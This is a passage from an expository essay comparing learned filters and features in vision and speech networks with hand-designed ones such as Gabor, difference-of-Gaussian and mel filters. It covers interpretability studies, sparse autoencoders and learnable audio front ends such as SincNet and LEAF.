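4. Compare every real filter with 10,000 reconstructions. If the closest one has a cosine similarity above 0.7 (0.8 for the smaller filters), count the filter as classified.

The commonest patterns in ConvNeXt V2, the network they studied most closely, resemble a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell curve minus a wider one:

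D(r) = exp(−r²/2σ₁²) / 2πσ₁² − exp(−r²/2σ₂²) / 2πσ₂², with σ₁ < σ₂

where r is the distance from the centre. This filter responds to a bright spot with darker surroundings, and reversing its sign gives a detector for dark spots. Vision researchers knew it well, since SIFT uses it to find its distinctive points and physiologists use it to describe cells in the retina. Other patterns resemble its derivatives, which respond to edges and lines. There are also crosses, which become more common with depth and which Babaiee and colleagues could not explain.

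| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Filters classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2 large | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| HorNet tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| MogaNet small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

The threshold is lenient, since at a similarity of 0.7 the matching pattern accounts for only about half of a filter's variation (0.7² = 0.49). But chance cannot explain the result, because two random 7 by 7 filters typically have a similarity of only about 0.14, positive or negative.

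Babaiee and colleagues write that more accurate networks generally have more filters that fit the patterns. The ConvMixer results support this, but within ConvNeXt V2 the share of filters that fit falls as accuracy rises. Training on more photographs does seem to help, and raised the share for the large version from 90.8 to 96.6 percent. There are also exceptions within networks, such as one layer of HorNet tiny where hardly any filters fit.

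In follow-up work, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, reduced the patterns to eight, which could replace thousands of trained filters with some loss of accuracy. Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, matched these to formulas from scale-space theory, which derives filters from the properties a vision system ought to have. One of the eight is a plain blob and one sharpens the image. The other six measure differences between nearby pixels, as HOG's −1, 0, 1 filter does. Lindeberg and colleagues note that the theory had established a need for such filters only in the first layer. Their good fit to deeper layers is an experimental finding and does not explain what purpose they serve there.

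Even when a filter deep in a network is readable, we cannot say what its unit responds to in a photograph unless we know what feature its input represents. A spot detector in the fifteenth layer, for example, slides over a channel from the fourteenth and finds places where that channel's feature is strong at the center and weak around it. The 6,624 depthwise filters in ConvNeXt V2 tiny have 6,624 × 49 = 324,576 weights, about 1.2 percent of the network's 28 million. Most of the other weights mix channels.

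### Patch filters in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and its first layer applies each filter once per patch instead of sliding it across the image. *Vision Transformer Visualization* (2022) describes an example with 768 filters. A 16 by 16 colour patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, so the layer does not have to discard any information. Many different sets of filters could preserve the whole patch, whether or not they look like regular patterns.

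*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, introduced the vision transformer and showed the principal components of its first-layer filters. The researchers thought these components looked like plausible building blocks for the fine structure of an image patch. But principal components summarise the whole set of filters, and they can look orderly even if many individual filters do not.

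*Patches Are All You Need?* (2022), by Asher Trockman and Zico Kolter, introduced ConvMixer, a convolutional network that also begins by splitting the image into patches, and showed its individual filters. Some were Gabor-like, others were colourful globs or rough edge detectors, and some looked much like noise. Trockman and Kolter suggested that longer training or more data might clean them up, and warned against reading too much into them.

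The training method matters as well. *Quick ViTs* (Nordström et al., 2025) found that the patch filters of DeiT III, which learned from labelled photographs, look qualitatively different from those of DINOv2, which is self-supervised, meaning that it learned from photographs without labels. This is a judgement by eye. There is little evidence about the models of 2026, and the companies behind the leading commercial ones keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot check whether their patch filters are still striped.

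### Agreement between separately trained networks

If separately trained networks end up with the same features, those features are less likely to be accidents of one training run. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested this by moving layers from one network to another. In the hardest version, they trained one network on man-made objects, copied its first n layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on natural objects. If the copied features are general, the new network should do as well as one trained entirely on natural objects.

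The first layer, with its Gabor-like filters and colour blobs, transferred well to a new task. Copying more layers lowered accuracy, and the loss grew with depth and with the difference between the two tasks. Some of the loss occurred because later features had specialised in the original task. Yosinski and colleagues also found a loss from separating neighbouring layers, whose units adapt to each other during training. Retraining did not fully restore the match between them. A drop in accuracy therefore does not measure specialisation alone. Even features from a distant task could work better than random ones.

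*The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, by Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, reports a different result for a later network, ResNet50. It kept 92.5 percent of its original accuracy in the same transfer from man-made to natural objects, even with all 49 convolutional layers copied. Smaller ResNets lost much more, nearly as much as the 2014 network. The larger, more accurate networks should not have transferred better if training inevitably made later layers specialised.

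ConvNeXt tiny lost no accuracy at any depth. Its accuracy was 86.9 percent with or without copied filters, and 86.2 percent when the filters were also shuffled between layers. However, this experiment copied only the depthwise filters and trained the channel-mixing weights from scratch. It is good evidence that the spatial patterns are interchangeable, but it does not show that deep units in the two networks respond to the same things.

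A more direct approach is to match the units themselves. Training puts them in an arbitrary order, so unit 12 in one network may correspond to unit 80 in another. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared the activity of units in separately trained networks to find the best one-to-one pairing. They also tried to predict one unit's activity from a few units in the other network, and looked for groups of units that together carry similar information. The outcome, as summarized in *Agent Embeddings* (2018), was that networks reliably learn the Gabor-like edge detectors of the early layers, while features closer to the meaning of the picture sometimes differ.

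More recent work compares whole layers, and researchers disagree about the result. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. Much of their evidence came from comparing nearest neighbours. For each item, such as a photograph with its caption, a program lists the ten other items that each network represents most similarly to that item. If the two networks' lists share three items, the score is 0.3. They found only a very weak trend with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items.

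Gröger and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), argued that larger networks can score higher on similarity for irrelevant reasons. One is that researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could produce a high score, and two 24-layer networks have 576. They shuffled the items to estimate how high the scores would be by chance, and corrected for this. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the growth in neighbour agreement remained after the correction, but the trend in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. As networks get larger, they become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

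*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the networks converge to. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that the correction itself can remove the CKA trend when researchers apply it to the best score over many layers, so it is still unclear whether networks converge by that measure.

Networks may also agree because of their design rather than their training. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, networks with random weights had an average CKA score of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained networks. This objection applies less to the Gabor-like filters of vision networks, because a first layer with random weights looks like noise. For deeper layers, a high similarity score means little unless it is compared with the score of untrained networks.

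## Learned visual features that no one had designed

Gabor filters and spot detectors were already in textbooks when researchers found them in trained networks, so researchers could recognize them. Other learned features have no hand-designed counterpart. Researchers have to work out from scratch what these features respond to and why they help the network, and don't always succeed.

### High-low frequency detectors

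While sorting the early units of InceptionV1, Chris Olah's group found that fifteen of the 256 units in the fourth layer respond where fine detail on one side meets coarse or blurred detail on the other. Ludwig Schubert, Chelsea Voss and others described these units in *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) and wrote that they would not have expected such a feature. Frequency here means how rapidly brightness changes across the picture, so it is high in tweed and low in a clear sky.

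They checked this description in three ways. Feature visualisations always showed a fine pattern next to a coarse one, even when the program had to make the images as varied as possible. The photographs that activated one unit most strongly included a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background, the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. Finally, they generated artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units covered the full circle.

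The strongest connections to these detectors come from two groups of third-layer units. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, both largely regardless of orientation. All fifteen detectors use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements. If H and L are the responses of the fine and coarse groups on each side, a detector for fine detail on the left computes roughly

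z = (H_left − L_left) + (L_right − H_right)

Suppose feathers give H = 0.9 and L = 0.1, and a blurred background gives H = 0.2 and L = 0.8. With the feathers on the left, z = 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. With feathers on both sides, z = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. With the feathers on the right, z = −1.4, which the network replaces with zero, so the network needs a different detector for that case.

This account is somewhat simplified. Schubert and colleagues found the two groups using matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights with a few recurring patterns, and they ignored some of the network's nonlinear steps. InceptionV1 also passes its channels through a narrow stage between these layers, which may make the groups look tidier than they are, but similar groups appeared in networks without this stage.

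The detectors probably help the network find the outlines of objects. A camera usually focuses on its subject and blurs the background, so a change in sharpness often marks an outline, even where the object and the background are equally bright. Of the twenty fifth-layer units with the strongest connections to the detectors, eight help detect boundaries. They combine signals from the detectors with edges and colour contrasts, and mostly respond the same way whichever side is sharper. Sharpness is only one clue, since it also changes within objects, as on the music player.

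An engineer might have given this kind of purpose for a designed feature, but Schubert and colleagues inferred it from the weights, without an experiment like the one that supported block normalisation in HOG. The general idea had a precedent in a boundary detector that David Martin, Charless Fowlkes and Jitendra Malik published in 2004. It compared the brightness, colour and texture in the two halves of a small disc. The surprise was that a network had units specifically for detecting where a sharp region meets a blurred one.

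Schubert and colleagues found similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always about 30 percent of the way through the network. All these networks had learned from photographs, so the feature might have reflected only how people use cameras.

### Similar cells in mice

Evidence from animals makes that less likely. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found cells in mice that resemble these detectors. They were trying to find out how much an image can change without weakening a neuron's response, and had not set out to look for such cells.

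Researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs, recorded the activity of thousands of neurons, and trained convolutional networks overnight to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, a program then generated 20 images that were as different from one another as possible but that should each produce at least 85 percent of the strongest response. When the researchers showed the mice these images, the same neurons' responses averaged about 75 percent of the strongest response.

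For many neurons, the images had two parts, one that always contained the same pattern and one that could contain any piece of a particular texture. In about 77 percent of the neurons that Ding and colleagues analysed, the texture had a higher frequency than the fixed pattern. They note the close parallel with the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1. The match is not exact, because those detectors respond to textures on both sides.

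In simulations, 99 percent of the neurons preferred images containing an object boundary, and 39 percent preferred a boundary marked only by a difference in frequency. These percentages are predictions by a convolutional network, so they might be biased towards the features that such networks tend to learn. Recordings from the real neurons partly address this concern. Images built from a fixed part and a texture excited the neurons to 86 percent of the level of the original images, while images made of texture alone reached only 31 percent.

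Physiologists had described Gabor-like cells decades before anyone saw similar filters in AlexNet, but high-low frequency detectors were found in a trained network before they were found in the brain. These detectors are a modest example of a trained network revealing something about images themselves, which is what Elad wanted from research.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

Few units get this much attention. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the automatic labelling method that matched so few first-layer filters in a copy of AlexNet. It uses photographs in which people have marked more than a thousand objects, parts, materials, textures and colours:

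1. Run the photographs through the network and record the unit's activity at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only the highest 0.5 percent of these values exceed.
3. Enlarge each map of activity to the size of the photograph and mark the region M where it exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare M with the region L that people labelled:

IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|

The sums include only photographs with labels of the relevant kind. The concept with the highest score becomes the unit's label, provided the score is above 0.04, which is a low threshold. If a unit's active regions cover 1,000 pixels, the labelled cars cover 3,000 and the two share 200, the score is 200/3,800, or about 0.05. The unit counts as a car detector although 80 percent of its active region lies outside cars.

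Many learned units do not match an object. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify places, 81 of the 256 units matched an object, and they covered only 40 different objects. In a similar network, people agreed on a description for more of the units, 194 of 256.

Bau and colleagues point out that a unit may also fail because its concept is not on the list. The list has no entry for fine texture to the left of coarse texture. Olah's group found a fifth-layer unit in InceptionV1 whose best match was "cat", although it seemed to respond to whiskers pointing left.

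Bau and colleagues then tested whether a network needs readable units. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of one layer, so that each new unit was a weighted combination of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 percent. But the next layer can undo the rotation, so that the network gives the same answers as before. A network's accuracy is therefore no evidence that its units are readable.

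### Removing units

Labelling a unit does not show that the network uses it. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses particular units by setting their output to zero, without retraining. Their network, VGG-16, sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Although it was trained only on the names of scenes, the 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, as well as parts, materials and colours. The activity of one unit alone distinguished photographs of aeroplanes from other pictures with 85.6 percent accuracy, on a collection of images the network had not been trained on.

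For the scene "ski resort", the four units whose removal did the most damage responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, where guessing would give 50. Removing larger groups had these effects:

| Units removed | Ski resort against other scenes | All 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
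| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The pattern was similar for the other scenes. Bau and colleagues chose the twenty units for their effect, whether or not anyone could name them, so the table shows that recognizing a scene depends mostly on a few units, but not that people can interpret all of them. They found that units important to many scenes matched concepts better than units important to one scene or none. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) explains why a single overall score can hide a unit's importance. A unit's selectivity for a class is a good predictor of its importance for individual classes, but a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy.

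Bau and colleagues also altered a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 units linked to trees eliminated more than half the tree area, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden. Activating units linked to doors could put a door where a window had been, but not in the sky. So a unit's effect can depend on the rest of the picture in ways that can't be predicted from its label.

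### The same idea in photographs, drawings and text

An aeroplane detector responds to things that look somewhat alike, but *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes units that respond to an idea in very different forms. The units are in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match pictures with captions. One responds to a picture of a spider, to the written word "spider", and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man, in costume or drawn. OpenAI compared it to cells that neuroscientists had found in the human brain in 2005, including one that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name. Other units respond to regions of the world, emotions, styles of art or signs of digital editing, and nobody knew how to write formulas for features like these.

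The units also helped researchers predict mistakes. A unit for finance responded both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, which suggested that writing could mislead CLIP. Researchers used dollar signs to activate the unit and got the model to classify a dog as a piggy bank. Another unit, for the Middle East, was also associated with terrorism, a link that an engineer designing the feature would have had good reason to leave out.

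But the researchers could not find a unit for everything CLIP recognises. CLIP can often tell that a photograph comes from San Francisco, and sometimes from which neighbourhood. They found no San Francisco unit and could not explain the ability as a combination of units for ideas like "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lies in a direction across many units, or in some more complicated arrangement.

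### More features than units

OpenAI described most of the units in this version of CLIP as readily interpretable. But *ESSI* (2026), which presents a way to search a vision model for concepts, calls readable units such as Gabor filters "the exception, not the norm" in networks in general. Most units are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 unit for cats and cars.

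The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer stores more features than it has units. A layer with 768 units can fit only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few features are active at once, they rarely interfere with one another.

Suppose a layer has two units and three features: fur in the direction (1, 0), wheels in the direction (0, 1) and grass in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to both fur and grass, and the second to both wheels and grass, so neither has a single meaning. Grass at strength 5 produces the activity (3, 4), but so does fur at strength 3 combined with wheels at strength 4.

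A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions dᵢ and the strengths fᵢ from many examples of the layer's activity x. It minimises

ℒ = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|, where x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

averaged over the examples. The first term measures the error of the reconstruction x̂, and the second makes it costly to use many or strong features. In the example, both descriptions have zero error. With λ = 0.1, grass alone costs 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and fur plus wheels costs 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, so the autoencoder prefers grass. The directions must have a fixed length, because the program could otherwise reduce the cost by lengthening every direction and shrinking the strengths.

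To compute a strength, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the units' activities, adds a constant and replaces negative results with zero. For grass at a strength of 5, the formula 5 × (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) − 20 would work. It gives 5 for the activity (3, 4) and 0 for wheels at (0, 5). For fur at (5, 0), it gives −5, which becomes 0.

The method can also go wrong in this example. A photograph that contained fur at strength 3 and wheels at strength 4 would produce the same activity, and the autoencoder would decode this activity as grass. The method works only if such combinations are rare.

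### Sparse autoencoders in vision models

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) notes that early sparse autoencoders trained directly on images learned edges, much as sparse coding did. Recent studies apply them to the internal activity of vision transformers instead. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) holds that people should be able to read the resulting explanations, test them in controlled experiments and use them to change the model's behaviour precisely.

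The number of features depends partly on what the researchers choose. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the autoencoder turns the 768 numbers for each image patch into 8,192 features. The researchers chose 8,192 before training, so it is not a count of the features the vision model had learned.

*Position* argues that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to find concepts they did not already know, but the clearest successes so far are with known ones. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied them to DINOv3, a self-supervised vision model. Without labels, the autoencoders recovered categories that people had marked in photographs, and did so better than older methods such as principal components on almost every measure. In ecological images, they identified parts of animals' anatomy. The study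 leaves new scientific findings to future work with specialists.

When there are thousands of features, researchers usually have another model propose names for them. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided photographs into 16 squares and had a captioning model describe each square. A language model was given the captions for five photographs that strongly activated a feature, along with the feature's activity in each square. It proposed a description of what the feature responds to, then used that description to predict the feature's activity in ten other photographs. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

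They tested three kinds of autoencoder on three vision models and three collections of photographs. Average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Some features had clear names, such as "branches" and "water", which most people in a small survey also recognised. The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality, such as how accurately it reconstructs the activity, were a poor guide to how well the descriptions predicted that activity.

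A feature with a low score may still have a human meaning. Turning parts of a photograph into captions loses visual information, so a feature that distinguishes sharp from blurred texture might score low because no caption mentioned sharpness. For the same reason, we cannot use the scores to estimate how many features people would be unable to name.

### Readable features from random networks

A high score for a feature's description also doesn't show that the network learned the feature in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe each feature, then scored the description by how well it could be used to identify the words that activated the feature. In many cases, especially with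 larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks.

Many features in the random networks responded to a single word or piece of a word, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract content. Heap and colleagues think a random network may preserve structure that was already in the text. Photographs also have a lot of structure, so the same could happen with vision models, but these experiments used only language models.

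Another test is whether autoencoders can recover features that researchers already know. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activity in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activity. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts fixed at or near random values scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

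### Unexpected features and unnamed ones

Schubert and colleagues wrote about high-low frequency detectors partly to answer a worry that researchers can understand only features they find intuitive. The detectors are a good counterexample. Researchers did not need to expect the feature to work out what it responds to, trace how earlier units produce it and suggest what it is for. The random-network results do not weaken this example much, because the explanation rests on the weights and artificial images as well as a readable description.

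But the detectors are a favourable case, because they are only a few layers from the pixels and form an orderly family. People are also more likely to write articles about units they have managed to explain. Rebuilding a learned feature by hand, as people have done for curve detectors, is a stricter test of such explanations.

A feature can be explainable even if it has no name. High-low frequency detectors had no name until researchers gave them one, and the higher MFCCs still have none, though their designers knew the formula and had a reason for including them. The opacity objection is harder to answer for CLIP's ability to recognise San Francisco. The concept has a familiar name and the model clearly uses information about it, but the researchers who looked for that information could not say where it was or how the model computed it.

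## Learned audio filters compared with the mel scale

The mel filterbank allows a stricter comparison than most visual features do, because its centre frequencies and bandwidths are exact numbers. Engineers can train a network's filters on raw sound and measure how far they end up from mel. A match proves very little if the filters started at mel and hardly moved, so the comparison also needs their initial values.

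### Filters from labelled speech

Speech researchers ran an early version of this test without deep networks. Hermansky (2004), in *Stochastic Techniques in Deriving Perceptual Knowledge*, reviewed work in which his group derived filters from recordings by linear discriminant analysis. This method looks for weighted sums of measurements that differ a lot between classes, such as vowels, and little within a class. If B is the covariance matrix of the class averages and W is the average covariance matrix within the classes, it chooses the weights w that maximise

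wᵀBw / wᵀWw

Suppose the average energies of two vowels differ by 2 units at both 500 Hz and 3,000 Hz. Among recordings of the same vowel, the energy has a variance of 1 at 500 Hz and 4 at 3,000 Hz, and the two energies vary independently. The best weights are then proportional to 2/1 and 2/4, so the measurement at 500 Hz gets four times the weight.

Malayath and Hermansky applied the method to the spectra of vowels in about three hours of telephone-quality American English from more than 200 speakers. The best weights formed ripples along the frequency axis that were narrower at low frequencies, which gives finer resolution there. The input was an ordinary Fourier spectrum, with frequencies evenly spaced in hertz, so the finer resolution was not built in.

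Valente and Hermansky, in *Discriminant linear processing of time-frequency plane*, repeated the analysis on 30 hours of telephone conversations. To measure the resolution, they took a bell-shaped bump g centred on frequency f, moved it by a small step μ, and calculated how much the weighted sums changed:

S(f) = ‖g(f)·A − g(f + μ)·A‖

where the matrix A holds the weights. A step of 25 Hz changed the sums more at low frequencies than at high ones. With steps of equal size on the Bark scale, the change was about the same everywhere. The Bark scale resembles the mel scale but comes from experiments on how one sound masks another. The recordings went up only to 4,000 Hz, so the match covers only that range.

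The derived weights also worked in a recogniser. On spoken digits from a different collection, 13 features per frame gave 86.5 percent accuracy, the same as PLP, which Hermansky had modelled on hearing.

Hermansky offered two explanations for the match. The first is that when a speaker changes the shape of the mouth, the resonances of the vocal tract shift roughly in proportion to their frequencies. If the resonance at 500 Hz rises by 10 Hz, those at 1,500 and 2,500 Hz rise by about 30 and 50 Hz, so a recogniser needs its finest resolution at low frequencies. He also argued that hearing probably existed before speech, and that speech evolved to be easy to hear. The resonance explanation, like the one based on the length of speakers' vocal tracts, does not depend on how people hear.

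He also wondered whether methods that learn from data waste much of it on "re-learning the same speech-specific knowledge". The digit result gives some support to this idea, since weights derived from conversations were useful on a different task without new training.

### Filters trained with the recogniser

Neural networks made it possible to train the filters together with the rest of the model. In early attempts, such as *Acoustic modeling with deep neural networks using raw time signal for LVCSR* (Tüske, Golik and colleagues, 2014), raw sound gave worse results than MFCCs.

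In *Speech Acoustic Modeling from Raw Multichannel Waveforms*, Hoshen, Weiss and Wilson trained a network on about 400 hours of spoken search queries with simulated noise and echoes. The network had 40 filters, each 25 milliseconds long, and training could change every weight. They trained it once from random weights and once from gammatone filters, a standard model of the ear's frequency analysis, with centre frequencies spaced in mel. Both runs produced similar-looking filters. Most were band-pass, with uneven spacing and bandwidths that grew with frequency, but they did not exactly match the mel scale.

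This is much better evidence of convergence than a run that starts with mel filters. However, Hoshen and colleagues copied the rest of the log-mel calculation, including its 25-millisecond windows, 10-millisecond steps and logarithm. Their network also performed slightly worse than one with fixed mel features. On clean recordings, its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, was 27.2 percent with a random start, compared with 25.6 percent for mel.

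Sainath, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Learning the speech front-end with raw waveform CLDNNs*, closed this gap by training a network with recurrent layers, which carry information from one moment to the next, on over 2,000 hours of speech. Weiss (2015), in *Training neural network acoustic models on (multichannel) waveforms*, reports error rates on clean speech of 13.7 percent with learned filters and 14.0 percent with log-mel features. In moderate noise, both gave 16.2 percent, and using them together reduced the error rate to 15.7 percent, so each apparently carried some information that the other lacked. Without recurrent layers, the learned filters did worse than log-mel features.

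The trained filters mostly resembled those of the ear, but more of them were at low frequencies. Of 40 filters, 20 lay below 1,000 Hz, compared with about 10 in the mel filterbank that Weiss used. When the engineers added more filters, some were no longer band-pass and responded to a series of harmonics, the evenly spaced frequencies that make up a voiced sound. The larger banks also had a clearer advantage over mel filters in heavy noise, where the error rate was 23.5 percent with 128 learned filters and 24.4 percent with 128 mel filters. The filters had started as gammatones, which approximate the ear's filters, so we cannot credit training with all of their resemblance to the ear.

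In *Learning filterbanks from raw speech for phone recognition* (2017), Neil Zeghidour and others approximated each triangular mel filter with a one-dimensional Gabor filter and then let training change all its weights. On TIMIT, a small collection of read English sentences, the share of speech sounds the network got wrong fell from 20.6 percent with ordinary mel features to 20.3 percent with the learned filters. It was 31.7 percent when the filters and the averaging step after them started from random weights. The centre frequencies of the filters that started from the mel scale mostly stayed on it, but their bandwidths became much more varied. Some developed a sharp onset and a slow decay, as in the auditory nerve.

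### SincNet and LEAF

Training has a simpler job if each filter depends on only two numbers. SincNet, which Mirco Ravanelli and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2018, uses filters that pass everything between a low cut-off f₁ and a high cut-off f₂ and block the rest:

g(n) = 2f₂ · sinc(2πf₂n) − 2f₁ · sinc(2πf₁n), with sinc(x) = sin(x)/x

where n is the position within the filter. Training sets only f₁ and f₂, and *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018) suggests the cut-offs of a mel filterbank as starting values. Every SincNet filter is band-pass by design, so only the choice of frequencies can tell us anything about training.

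In *Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018), a network trained to identify speakers concentrated its filters on the range of voice pitch, which averages 133 Hz for men and 234 Hz for women, and on frequencies near 500 Hz, the average lowest resonance of English vowels. Ordinary convolutional filters trained on the same task also favoured low frequencies but had no clear peaks at the resonances. *Interpretable Convolutional Filters with SincNet* (2018) concludes that the filterbank adapts to its task. This is plausible because pitch helps to identify a speaker, and MFCCs discard most pitch information.

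Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, made every stage of the mel calculation learnable. Their filters are one-dimensional Gabor filters with an adjustable centre frequency and bandwidth. An adjustable formula also replaces the logarithm:

P(t) = (E(t) / (ε + M(t))^α + δ)^r − δ^r

E(t) is the energy in a channel at time t, M(t) is a running average of its recent energy, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training sets α, δ, r and how quickly M updates. If α is close to 1, a steady hum gives nearly the same output whether it is loud or soft, because E and M are about equal. HOG's block normalisation similarly reduces the effect of contrast in photographs.

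LEAF averaged 76.9 percent accuracy across eight tasks, from birdsong to language identification, compared with 73.9 percent for ordinary log-mel features. Most of the gain came from its new compression step, which replaces the logarithm. Fixed mel filters with the new step reached 76.0 percent, while LEAF's filters with the logarithm reached 74.6 percent. LEAF's filters started on the mel scale and stayed close to it. They changed mainly at the two ends of the scale, and the lowest filter, for example, moved from about 100 Hz to 60 Hz.

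Zeghidour and colleagues took the fact that the filters stayed near the mel scale as a sign that the scale is a strong starting point. But the filters would also stay near it if training could barely move them from any starting point.

### Changing the starting point

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends that do not Learn*, measured how much training changes LEAF's filters. They started the filters on the mel scale, on the Bark scale, at equal spacing in hertz, or at random. They then trained the filters either to detect when someone is speaking or to identify 397 species of birds, whose songs cover quite different frequencies from speech. For each filter, they calculated the Jensen-Shannon distance between its frequency responses before and after training, which is 0 for identical responses and 1 for responses that do not overlap.

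In speech detection, the trained filters ended an average distance of 0.13 from their mel start and 0.07 from their equally spaced start. The filters moved more in the bird task, but their layout still resembled the starting one, except that the random filters drifted towards equal spacing. Equal spacing gave the best results of the four starts on both tasks, with 73.4 percent accuracy on the bird task compared with 71.8 percent for the mel start. Filters that start on the mel scale can therefore stay near it even when another arrangement works better.

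Yadav and Zeghidour (2022), in *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, compared starting points for learned filters on AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sounds of all kinds. The trained filters followed a scale similar to the one they had started on, which contradicts the paper's introduction, where supervised filters are said to end up in similar configurations regardless of their start. LEAF also did better from a mel start, with an average precision of 0.380 (1 is perfect), than from random starts, with 0.365 to 0.368. Fixed mel features also scored 0.380.

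When Yadav and Zeghidour trained LEAF without labels, by having the network recognise which clips came from the same recording, its filters moved further from their starting positions than they had with labels. Filters with random starts ended up almost evenly spaced in hertz rather than following the mel scale. They then trained a simple classifier on the network's output to recognise 35 spoken commands. Accuracy was 75.8 and 76.1 percent with random starts and 75.0 percent with the mel start, but results from one starting method could vary by 3 points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Fixed mel features reached 61.2 percent. LEAF scored between 57.4 and 63.6 percent when its compression step was not trained, so that step again seems to matter most.

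Anderson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure gets stuck. In *EfficientLEAF*, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner tried training the filters with larger steps so that they would change more. Some filter settings then converged, but the network became less accurate. The training procedure may still be at fault, but making the filters change more is not enough to improve them. On six tasks, neither LEAF nor the faster EfficientLEAF consistently beat a fixed mel filterbank.

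LEAF and SincNet may be a poor test of convergence, because their filters are much more restricted than those of Hoshen and colleagues. In *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR*, Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues (2025) removed as much inherited design as they could. They dropped the logarithm and the imitation of mel's averaging, and used a general stack of small convolutional layers after the first filterbank. When they trained the network from random weights on LibriSpeech, 960 hours of audiobooks, the first layer still developed band-pass filters similar to gammatones.

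The following table compares three experiments in which training could change every filter weight. It gives the error rate in percent, for speech sounds in TIMIT and for words in the other two.

| Training speech | Fixed log-mel | Mel or gammatone start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT, about 5 hours | 20.6 | 20.3 | 31.7 |
| Search queries, about 400 hours | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| LibriSpeech, 960 hours | 5.6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

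The starting point made a large difference only with the smallest collection. This suggests that a few hundred hours of speech can replace the knowledge in an auditory starting point, though the networks differed in other ways too. Perhaps free filters can move when LEAF's do not because a random filter responds a little to every frequency, so training can strengthen whichever response is useful. A narrow Gabor filter responds only near its centre, so training gets almost no information about distant frequencies. I know of no experiment that has tested this explanation.

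### Why log-mel input has lasted

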